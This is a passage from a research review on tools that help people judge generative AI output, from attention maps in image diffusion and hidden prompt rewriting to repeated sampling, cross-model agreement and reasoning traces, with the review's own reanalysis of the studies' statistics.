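4. The software subtracts part of the estimated noise and returns to step 3 with the slightly cleaner grid.
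5. After the last round, a decoder enlarges the grid into a full-size picture.

Step 3 usually includes a refinement called guidance. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

noise estimate = estimate without prompt + g × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If the two estimates for one number in the grid are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale g of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.9. At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect, and higher values make the picture follow it more strictly.

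A tool can decode the grid after any round and show the unfinished picture. It can also draw an attention map for a single word, such as "apple", by collecting the weight that each position in the grid gives to it. Many tools add these maps up over all the rounds. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, keep a separate map for each of 30 rounds, so that users can see when a word settles on a region. To measure how spread out a map is, they calculate its entropy:

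H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the word's attention at position i. With four positions, the entropy is 0 if all the attention is at one position and log 4, about 1.39, if it is spread equally. Their tool also compares the attention maps of two words. For a red apple on a wooden table, the map for "apple" concentrates on the fruit, while the map for "table" spreads over the surface below. Xiao and Legrady warn that viewers may mistake such maps for proof of what caused the picture.

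### Tools that teach the process

Diffusion Explainer is a web page where users pick one of 13 prepared prompts, move through the denoising steps with a slider and click on each component to see how it works. It can also compare two prompts, such as one for a cute bunny with and without a mention of Pixar, and show how their images diverge. Lee and colleagues tested it on 56 people who said they knew little about AI. Each person used both Diffusion Explainer and a popular blog post about Stable Diffusion, and 44 preferred Diffusion Explainer. On five-point scales, participants gave it an average of 4.16 for understanding how a changed prompt affects the image, compared with 2.86 for the blog post, and 4.29 for understanding the guidance scale, compared with 2.91.

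These figures measure how much people thought they had learned. Participants took a three-question quiz on each tool, but it only checked that they had used the tool, for example by asking which guidance values the page offered. Lee and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than two answers right for either tool and did not use the quiz to compare the tools. Nobody had to predict the effect of a new prompt or explain a bad picture. The blog post also covered the network's design and training, which Diffusion Explainer mostly leaves out, so some of Diffusion Explainer's advantage may come from covering less.

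*Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability* (Auman, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar page built around relevance maps. The software stores the network's internal values during generation, then works backward through the layers to divide the credit for the result among the words and the parts of the picture. Thirty-five students and researchers rated their understanding of Stable Diffusion at 1.97 out of 5 before using the page and 3.83 afterward. The study had no control group, so it does not show whether a page of plain text would have done as well. The plots and graphs were the hardest part to understand, with a rating of 3.77.

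The example from Auman and colleagues also shows how a user could misread the display. For a photo of a cat sitting on a window sill, "cat" and "sitting" had high relevance and "window" had little, yet the finished picture closely matched the prompt. A user who inferred from the low score that the window was missing would be wrong, and could have checked faster by looking at the picture.

Xiao and Legrady tested their tool with eight people who had backgrounds in machine learning, visualization or image generation. Participants had to read information off the display, such as which of two words dominated a region late in the process and how many phases the timeline had. Most correctly reported four phases, but the software always divides the process into four, so this shows only that they could read the timeline. Participants gave median ratings of at least 4 out of 5 for the timeline and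 for understanding the process. One response revealed that the interface could load the wrong map when a file was missing, which Xiao and Legrady then fixed.

### What counts as an error in a picture

No one in these three studies was asked to find a fault in a picture. To test whether people can, researchers need a standard for what counts as a fault.

The simplest standard for judging a generated picture is its prompt. Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, checked 430 DALL-E 3 pictures of museum curators and of women in creative professions against their prompts, which ChatGPT had written. The check covered the person's age, hair, clothes, glasses, name tag and clipboard, wherever the prompt specified them. Of 710 specified details, 15.6 percent were wrong. Glasses were wrong about 4 percent of the time, and ages a third to a half of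 the time. Some descriptions of hair, such as "neatly styled", were so vague that Spennemann counted any result as correct. OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in March 2025, so the error rates are out of date, but the same checklist would work on a newer model.

A prompt rarely says all that the user has in mind, so it can't always settle whether a picture is wrong. Guo, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PrompTHis*, interviewed an artist whose prompt contained the words "head" and "shoulder" and produced a picture with shampoo in it. The artist changed the prompt to get rid of the shampoo. Another time, robotic animals appeared that the artist had not asked for, but the artist liked them and added them to the next prompt. Both pictures departed from the request, and only the artist could say that the shampoo was a mistake and the animals were not.

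Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same picture to copy and measuring how close they get. This task is artificial because people seldom know exactly what they want in advance. Researchers can instead let people make what they like and ask whether the result matches their expectations, which measures satisfaction.

### Tools for correcting a picture

*PROMPTCHARM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses both approaches. It shades each word of the prompt by its attention weight and highlights the matching part of the picture when the user points at a word. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a wolf sitting next to a human child under a full moon and gets several wolves and no child. Pointing at "wolf" highlights much of the picture. The user halves the weight of "wolf" with a slider, regenerates the picture and gets one wolf and one child. The user can guess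 from the highlighting why the child is missing and what to try next, though they can see that the child is missing without it.

Twelve people, most with little experience of image generators, each tried to copy three pictures. They used a different tool for each picture: a plain prompt box, a prompt box with Promptist, which rewrites the prompt and shows the new version, and the full PromptCharm. Wang and colleagues scored the copies by structural similarity, which compares patterns of light and dark in corresponding parts of two pictures and is 1 when the pictures are identical.

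| Tool | Picture 1 (one subject) | Picture 2 (several subjects) | Picture 3 (several subjects) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt box | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.443 | 0.479 |
| Visible automatic rewriting | 0.707 | 0.529 | 0.487 | 0.574 |
| PromptCharm | 0.708 | 0.606 | 0.631 | 0.648 |

PromptCharm helped with the two complicated pictures but was no improvement over automatic rewriting on the simple one. Each picture's figures come from only about four people. PromptCharm also includes a searchable collection of styles and a brush for redoing part of a picture, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the attention maps. Eleven of the 12 people found the word shading helpful, but they rated the slider highest. In a second study, another 12 people designed their own pictures and rated how well the results matched their expectations. PromptCharm averaged 5.9 out of 7, compared with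 4.4 for the plain box and 4.8 for automatic rewriting.

PrompTHis organizes the user's past attempts rather than exposing the inside of the model. It places similar pictures near each other and connects them with lines that show which words of the prompt changed. Eleven postgraduate students used it to analyze three recorded sessions of 15 to 26 prompts each, and Guo and colleagues scored their answers against a list of expected keywords. The students scored 82 percent on identifying the themes a session went through, 97 percent on identifying the words that separated two groups of pictures, and 78 percent on describing the effects of particular words. On the last task, some noticed a word's most obvious effect but missed what it did in other prompts. No one attempted the tasks without PrompTHis, so the scores do not show how much it helped.

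Guo and colleagues also watched six people, most of them professional artists or designers, create pictures with the tool. One designer kept getting poor pictures and traced the problem to the point where the words "album cover" had entered the prompt. Removing the phrase led to better results. The designer had diagnosed the problem, but already knew that the pictures were poor.

Other tools are designed to give users control. *Noise Pilot* (Smith, Almeda and colleagues, 2026) let nine artists rearrange the denoising loop for two weeks, and some made pictures that no prompt could have produced.

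None of these studies mixed faithful and faulty pictures and counted how many of each people accepted with and without the tool, so they don't measure how well the tools help people tell the two apart. Researchers could adapt Spennemann's checklist for such a test. Participants could see pictures alongside their detailed prompts, with one detail wrong in half the pictures, and mark any mistakes they find. Word maps might help by highlighting where a missing object, such as the clipboard, should be. But they might also falsely reassure people, because a word's map can highlight a region even when the object isn't in the picture.

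### Comparing prompts to find bias

Some faults show only across several pictures. For example, twenty portraits of executives suggest a stereotype if they all show white men, though one such portrait would not. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool to help ordinary users find such patterns and report them to developers. Forty-five students spent 40 minutes using it to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion. The screen starts with one prompt, and users can switch to a view that shows the pictures for two prompts side by side.

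The students spent 82.6 percent of their time in the side-by-side view and based 74 percent of their 164 reports on comparing the outputs of different prompts. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until pictures of clearly better quality appeared next to them for "Indian people". Several others noticed a problem only when they went back through their earlier prompts. Comparing outputs gave the students information that a single output lacked. Examples of runner-up species helped people reject wrong bird labels for much the same reason.

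Deng and colleagues had no comparison group working without the side-by-side view, so the 74 percent describes how students searched but doesn't measure how many more harms the view helped them find. The tool also encouraged comparison by offering examples laid out as pairs. Because every picture starts from random noise, two small batches can differ by chance.

Checking the reports was difficult too. Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers, and on average 80 percent of those who checked a report could understand why its author found the output harmful, though that doesn't confirm the harm. In a few cases, the whole research team understood a report that most of the workers did not, possibly because its author belonged to a group with few members among the workers. Developers interviewed for the project said they have no ground truth for harms of this kind, and a majority vote could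 silence the people best placed to notice them. Without ground truth, researchers can't count false alarms or missed harms.

### Prompts rewritten out of sight

Many commercial image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before making the image. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for a banana, and the system expanded the request into a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. According to UX Magazine's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*, OpenAI said it rewrote prompts to make descriptions richer, remove the names of public figures and make the people in the pictures more diverse. If users don't see the rewritten prompt, its effects can look like inexplicable faults.

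The clearest case is from 2022, when Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". The picture showed a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar prompt produced a sign reading "FEMALE". According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022), OpenAI confirmed that it added a race and gender to prompts about people that specified neither. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* had announced a technique for such prompts, but did not explain how it worked. The full prompt would have shown Zhang that the system had added a word to the end, where the model treated it as the text of the sign. Completing the sentence would probably have fixed the problem.

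In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril describes another case, found while testing prompts about candidates in the 2024 European election. A German prompt about the politician Hannah Neumann giving a speech was rewritten as an English one about "a blonde female politician". A user who got a picture of a stranger could have learned from the rewritten prompt that the image model never received the name, so retrying with the same name would be pointless. Programmers could read the rewritten prompt through OpenAI's programming interface for DALL-E 3, but the regular interface did not show it. Spennemann later copied such prompts from a panel next to the image in ChatGPT, so at least some users could find them if they looked.

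A rewritten prompt can also show that a fault came from somewhere else. Baum and Villasenor requested "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 young, apparently white men in business clothes. A typical rewritten prompt specified a tailored suit and a modern office with a view of the skyline, which accounts for the clothes and the setting. None of the 20 prompts mentioned race, gender or age, so the image model must have supplied those. For "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt called for a diverse group, but slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed one. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, describes the same mismatch. The system had added people of several ethnicities to the prompt for a farm scene, but the picture did not show them well. Users who read the rewritten prompt therefore still have to check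 the picture.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much hidden prompt rewriting can worsen results. They gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts each to copy a picture with DALL-E 2, with DALL-E 3, or with DALL-E 3 while the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts. A neural network scored how similar each result was to the target. DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 points higher than DALL-E 2 when it received prompts mostly as people had typed them, but hidden rewriting cut this lead by 58 percent, to 0.0069 points. GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details to the prompts or subtly changed their meaning.

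About half of DALL-E 3's original lead came from people adapting their prompts to it, mainly by writing longer descriptions as they saw what the model could do. Hidden rewriting makes this learning harder, because a person who changes one word cannot tell whether the next picture reflects that word or something GPT-4 added. Jahani and colleagues did not test whether showing people the rewritten prompts would have recovered the loss. In the PromptCharm study, people who could see the rewritten prompt did better than those with a plain box, but the setup favored rewriting because Promptist adds style keywords. Wang and colleagues had generated the target pictures from prompts with such keywords, then removed the keywords from the starting prompts.

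Newer systems still rewrite prompts automatically. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its main model, such as GPT-5.5, revises the prompt before generating an image, and the revised text is available in a field called "revised_prompt". OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for programmers, also lists partial images that an application can receive before the final one. The company that builds the application decides whether end users see the revised prompt or the partial images.

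## Several answers to the same question

Seeing the runner-up species helped people reject wrong bird labels, and students who searched for harmful pictures mostly found them by comparing the results of different prompts. Comparison is even easier to arrange with text, because the software can send the same prompt again and show both answers side by side. If the answers contradict each other, even a reader who knows nothing about the subject can see that at least one is wrong.

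### Why a second try can come out differently

The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so answers vary more when the model spreads its probability over more options. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.999 as the capital of France, about one run in a thousand would produce something else. If it spread its probability over a dozen birth years for a little-known sculptor, several runs would produce several years. An early draw also affects the rest of the answer. Once an answer has named the wrong country, the supporting details tend to be about that country too.

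Developers can change the amount of variation with a setting called temperature. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly identical answers. The model's underlying uncertainty is the same, but the user can no longer see the alternatives.

Contradictory answers are a reason for doubt because at most one can be right, and because they suggest that the model learned nothing that clearly favors one of them. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three answers about a man named Rodrigo. One calls him a footballer at Manchester City, another a footballer at Atlético Madrid, and the third a Costa Rican actor and musician, so a reader should probably believe none of them.

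Software can also use agreement between answers without showing it to users. Cheng and colleagues credit self-consistency to Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who had a model reason through a problem several times and kept the most common final answer. Later programs, such as SelfCheckGPT, test whether each sentence of an answer is consistent with other answers sampled from the model. These programs have to compare meanings, since different words, such as "footballer" and "football player", can make the same claim. They usually use a second model to judge whether one text implies the other.

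### Two models that are right equally often

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and both are right 80 percent of the time. Model A has an 80 percent chance of being right on each try, whatever the question. Model B is always right on 80 of the questions and always wrong on the other 20. A user who sees one answer per question cannot tell the models apart. The table shows the average results when the user also sees a second answer.

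| First answer | Second answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 64 | 80 |
| Right | Contradicts it | 16 | 0 |
| Wrong | Agrees | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong | Contradicts it | 16 | 0 |

With Model A, the second answer contradicts 16 of the 20 wrong answers. A user who accepts an answer only when both tries agree will accept 80 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones, for a discrimination of 60 points. Of the 68 accepted answers, 64 are right. When the tries disagree, the first answer is right half the time, so the user knows that the question needs checking but not which answer to believe.

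Model B's two tries always agree, so seeing the second answer doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination is zero). It may well make the user more confident in all 20 wrong answers.

Further samples from Model A catch more wrong answers but also raise more false alarms. At least one of n further samples contradicts a wrong first answer with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ, which is 80 percent for one sample and 96 percent for two. For a right first answer, the probability is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which rises from 20 to 36 percent. Taking the most common of three answers works better than distrusting every contradicted answer, and it is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent. For Model B, the most common answer is right 80 percent of the time however many samples the software draws.

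Real models make both kinds of error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A larger share of the larger models' errors were therefore self-consistent, like Model B's.

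Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much the samples differ in meaning. Given one right and one wrong answer, guessing would rank them correctly 50 percent of the time. The detector did so 82 to 92 percent of the time when the error varied across samples, but only 36 to 54 percent of the time when the error was self-consistent. The poor result nearly follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors are those on which the samples do not differ in meaning. The more informative result is that detectors that do not compare samples, including one based on the model's token probabilities, also did worse on these errors.

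### One, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, the largest experiment on showing people repeated answers from a chatbot, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about a fifth of the people in a pilot study knew or guessed the answer, the United Kingdom. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages from an "AI assistant", then answered three questions without looking anything up.

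Lee and colleagues made the passages by running ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, until they had one that named the United Kingdom and one that named Germany. They edited both by hand so that the supporting details differed only in the country, and made reworded versions of each. They showed each possible sequence of right and wrong passages to 18 people, with two sequences for one passage, four for two passages and eight for three.

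In a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, inconsistent passages lowered people's rating of the AI's capacity by 0.16 standard deviations and raised their comprehension score by 0.13. Both effects are small. The gain in comprehension appeared among people who read two passages (0.11) but was not significant among those who read three. It was largest on the question about the main answer (0.24), with no gain on a detail that was the same in every passage. One participant said that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

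The order of the passages also affected scores, which fell by 0.25 standard deviations on the main question when the leftmost passage was wrong. Designers of a real interface cannot avoid this by putting the right answer first, because they don't know in advance which answer is right. Many people who saw three passages seem to have chosen the answer that appeared most often. One was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

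Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched from their own answer to the AI's, which they defined as the answer in most of the passages. The table combines their groups by whether the passages agreed, with a single passage counted as agreement.

| Passages | Began wrong, switched to the AI's right answer | Began right, switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
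| Two of three gave the same answer | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the AI, but the effect was about the same whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. On these figures, discrimination was zero without dissent and 2 points with it. The groups are small, and the table leaves out everyone who read one right and one wrong passage, because those passages have no majority. These excluded readers are the ones for whom the regression showed a benefit.

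That benefit is doubtful. People who read consistent passages and people who read inconsistent ones had similar raw comprehension scores, and a difference appeared only after adjusting for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. That adjustment matters because the score counted true answers, so a person who read only wrong passages and understood them perfectly would still get the main question wrong.

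But when people saw two passages, the passages contradicted each other if and only if exactly one was right, so no regression can separate the effect of the contradiction from the effect of having one right passage to read. With three passages, the effects can be separated because a right majority may be unanimous or split. In that case, the regression found no significant gain in comprehension.

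The experiment also used only one question, with one plausible wrong answer, and the edited passages made the contradiction unusually clear. In a preliminary study of 60 pairs of unedited ChatGPT answers, Lee and colleagues found that the most common difference was rewording. Other pairs gave the same main answer with different or additional details. People comparing real answers have to sort through these differences to find the ones that matter.

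Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model is less accurate, and one when it is right more than about 90 percent of the time. This fits poorly with their own simulation, in which they resampled their participants to imitate models of different accuracy and the estimated benefit of two answers grew as accuracy rose. Their case for a single answer is based instead on the risk that an extra one will teach people something false.

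### Marking the claims that vary

Reading several long answers is tiring. Before designing RELIC, Cheng and colleagues watched five people look up facts with a standard interface to a language model. None generated more than five answers to a question, and one said that even with ten answers he would read only three. RELIC does the comparing for the user:

1. The model writes a main answer and a set of further samples, 20 in the published example.
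2. A language model breaks the main answer into single claims, such as a person's year of birth.
3. Another model compares each claim with every sample and decides whether the sample supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
4. A small bar beside each keyword shows the result, with blue for support and orange for contradiction.
5. When the user clicks on a keyword, RELIC lists the alternatives from the other samples, along with the sentences they came from.

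Users can also edit the text, and RELIC then checks the new wording against the samples.

Ten people tried RELIC on a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo. All ten said they would never deliberately ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times and compare the answers. With RELIC, they readily looked through the samples and made sensible corrections. When the samples named different Massachusetts towns as Featherstone's birthplace, some people changed the text to say only that he was born in Massachusetts. One person replaced "2007" with "2000s" for the same reason.

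Participants disagreed about what to do with claims that most samples neither supported nor contradicted. Some deleted them, while others kept them if they were minor details. One person kept the phrase "after much trial and error", which no other sample supported, because it made sense. Participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use and 4.6 for how confident they felt using it.

Cheng and colleagues do not report how many errors people removed or left in, and nobody did the task without RELIC. The study therefore shows that people can use the display, but not that their biographies became more accurate. Editing toward agreement is risky because a blue bar means only that the claim matches what the model usually writes. One participant felt comfortable when the orange bars turned blue, but also wanted outside sources, having seen models make errors confidently. Cheng and colleagues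 acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee truth.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), people compared ten responses to the same prompt, and some took consistency as a sign of accuracy. One valued the ten outputs for "a little bit more confirmation". But if a model behaves like Model B on the question, agreement among its responses is not evidence that they are correct.

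### When the answers agree

Two recent experiments tested how people respond to agreement between answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the technical specifications, and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right.

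| Partial verdicts | What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Combined verdict only | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8 points |
| Agree | All three verdicts | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5 points |
| Disagree | Combined verdict only | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15 points |
| Disagree | All three verdicts | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16 points |

When people could see that the partial verdicts agreed, they accepted more of the advice, both right and wrong, and the share of errors they caught fell from 37.5 to 25 percent. Seeing a disagreement changed almost nothing. People caught more errors on cars where the partial verdicts disagreed even when they could not see the disagreement, perhaps because something about those cars looked odd. This comparison rests on only eight wrong verdicts of each kind.

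Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 61.8 percent with the combined verdict alone to 63.1 percent with all three verdicts. It reached 66.9 percent when each verdict came with an explanation. The advice was usually right, so people scored better simply by following it more often. Anyone who had accepted every verdict would have scored 75 percent.

The study shows that people treat agreement between answers as evidence of correctness even when it is not. It could not test whether they would learn to use disagreement that predicts errors, because disagreement did not predict errors in this study and participants received no feedback or explanation of what a disagreement might mean.

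In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, and was right 70 percent of the time. GPT-4o put the advisers' reasons into words. Before seeing the advice, participants made their own prediction about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date.

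Three advisers led to better decisions than one on the income task (73.7 against 70.6 percent correct) and the dating task (a median of 68 against 64 percent). The reoffending task showed no significant difference, and five advisers were no better than three on any task. The gain from three may have little to do with people's judgment. If advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and make partly different mistakes, the majority is right more often than any one of them, so people who follow it will do better even if they don't scrutinize the advice.

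The figures on switching support this reading. They cover cases where a person's first prediction differed from that of the majority of three advisers. On the income task, people switched to a unanimous panel's prediction 90 percent of the time when it was right and 79 percent when it was wrong. When one adviser dissented, the rates fell to 46 and 40 percent. On the other two tasks, people switched to a unanimous panel's prediction slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Some people saw few unanimous panels that were wrong, so these averages are rough, but dissent again seems to have lowered trust in good and bad advice alike.

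When one of five advisers disagreed with the rest, switching fell from 67 to 38 percent on the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent on the dating task. When the advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate than before they saw the advice, and on two of the three tasks they were less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but the majority was also least reliable in those cases, so people had less to gain from following it.

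### Asking a different model

If a model makes the same error every time, sampling it again won't reveal the error, but asking another company's model might. Few people compare chatbots this way. The benefit would depend on whether different models make the same mistakes.

Tan and colleagues found little overlap between models' self-consistent errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where a Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Other studies are more discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that erred at random would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. Actual models agreed substantially more often, especially if they came from the same company or were both accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*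 (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The Colombian figure covers only models that were already wrong, and those models had few wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues counted all the questions the first model got wrong, including those the second model got right. A user who has one wrong answer needs the second kind of figure, but 9.6 percent is probably too optimistic. It comes from a single pair of older models and excludes questions on which the second model only sometimes made the same mistake.

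Forecasts from different models overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. It cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable because some events surprise every forecaster. Still, a user who consults all three models about the future learns only slightly more than by consulting one.

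A conflicting answer can make people more careful. In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), people tried to identify deceptive reviews with the help of a model's prediction. Showing them a contrary prediction, with an argument for it, reduced over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy. If accuracy stayed level, people must also have rejected more of the right predictions. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people could choose when to see a second opinion on an AI system's reading of a text's sentiment. Those who asked for one at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the system relatively often. Generating second opinions only on request also saves the cost of producing answers that nobody reads.

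The most encouraging results come from people who knew the subject well. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments for *AI, Take the Wheel* in which nine teams of experienced players worked with AI agents built on various models. On team questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. An agent picked at random would have been right 59.4 percent of the time, and always choosing a correct answer when either agent gave one would have reached only 77.6 percent.

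The players relied on agreement between the agents. When both agents gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82 percent of the time. When the agents disagreed and only one was right, the rate fell to 45 percent. Teams did worst when one agent repeated their own mistake, failing to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5 percent of the time. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer of their own in more than 10 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent overall.

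But good players can often recognize a right answer that they could not recall, and check it against the clues in the question. They can test a second candidate, as one can test a drawn path in Fok and Weld's maze, rather than treat it as a vote. Teams also got better with practice at choosing between agents that disagreed, picking the right one 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later. No team played with only one agent, so the tournaments do not show how much the second one added. Choosing the agent with the higher confidence score was right about as often as tossing a coin.

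## Reasoning traces shown to people who cannot check the answer

The quiz players could test a suggested answer against the clues. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry usually has no such test, so a second answer is just another claim to take on trust. A reasoning trace may not help much more. It sets out steps toward the answer, often with doubts and corrections, but a reader who could not have solved the problem may be unable to tell which steps are sound.

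### Hard science problems with half the answers wrong

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested such readers with math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who know the vocabulary but mostly cannot solve problems at this level. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which exposes its full reasoning trace. Each participant judged whether the answers to eight problems were correct; four were right and four were wrong. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

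Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw different material:

- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** R1's full trace as well.
- **Reasoning summary:** another model's summary of the trace, in under 250 words.
- **Argument for the answer:** an explanation of why the answer was correct, which a different model wrote afterward.
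- **Arguments for and against:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not be.

One problem is to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly answers π²/4 − 2. In its trace, it uses a shortcut for integrals of this form, checks the shortcut by deriving it again, and works through the rest. The summary keeps the shortcut but skips most of the calculation. The case against the answer lists possible mistakes, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2. R1 made none of them, but a reader who knows no calculus cannot tell whether it did.

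The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Discrimination depends on both the share of wrong answers that people accept and the share of right answers they accept. The table gives both acceptance rates and the discrimination calculated from them.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
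|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures contradict much of this. They write that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but all four kinds of explanation lowered it. They also write that only the two-sided group both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the summary group did too. People shown traces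 told right answers from wrong ones as well as people shown two-sided arguments did, and both groups judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly.

Greater trust alone would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally, but traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The argument for the answer raised both rates, though not equally, so it is closer to the paper's description.

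The data support a narrower conclusion, that traces did not help people catch errors. People shown traces still accepted about 54 percent of the wrong answers, and the whole gain came from their accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. With two-sided arguments, half the gain came from catching errors. If that difference is real, two-sided arguments would be the better choice when a wrong answer is dangerous.

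### How much of this could be chance

About 100 wrong answers per group is a small number. (The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups imply 96, which suggests that each lost a participant.) The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's percentage and the true one. For a true rate near 50 percent and 100 judgments, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

The difference between two such groups has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. By the usual 95 percent standard, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the difference exceeds roughly twice that, or about 14 points. The next table applies the same calculation to each group's difference from the answer-only group.

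| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | +14.6 ± 13 | −0.2 ± 14 | +14.8 ± 19 |
| Reasoning summary | +5.6 ± 13 | −3.2 ± 14 | +8.8 ± 19 |
| Argument for the answer | +13.6 ± 13 | +3.8 ± 14 | +9.8 ± 19 |
| Arguments for and against | +7.3 ± 14 | −7.3 ± 14 | +14.6 ± 20 |

People accepted more right answers with traces and with one-sided arguments. These are the only two differences that exceed their margins, both narrowly, and they could still be due to chance. The margins are valid only if all judgments are independent, but each person made several. A correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgments would widen the margin for traces from 13.0 to 14.8 points, slightly more than the difference. The table also contains eight comparisons of acceptance rates, and if no explanation had any effect, the chance that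 at least one would exceed its margin is about one in three.

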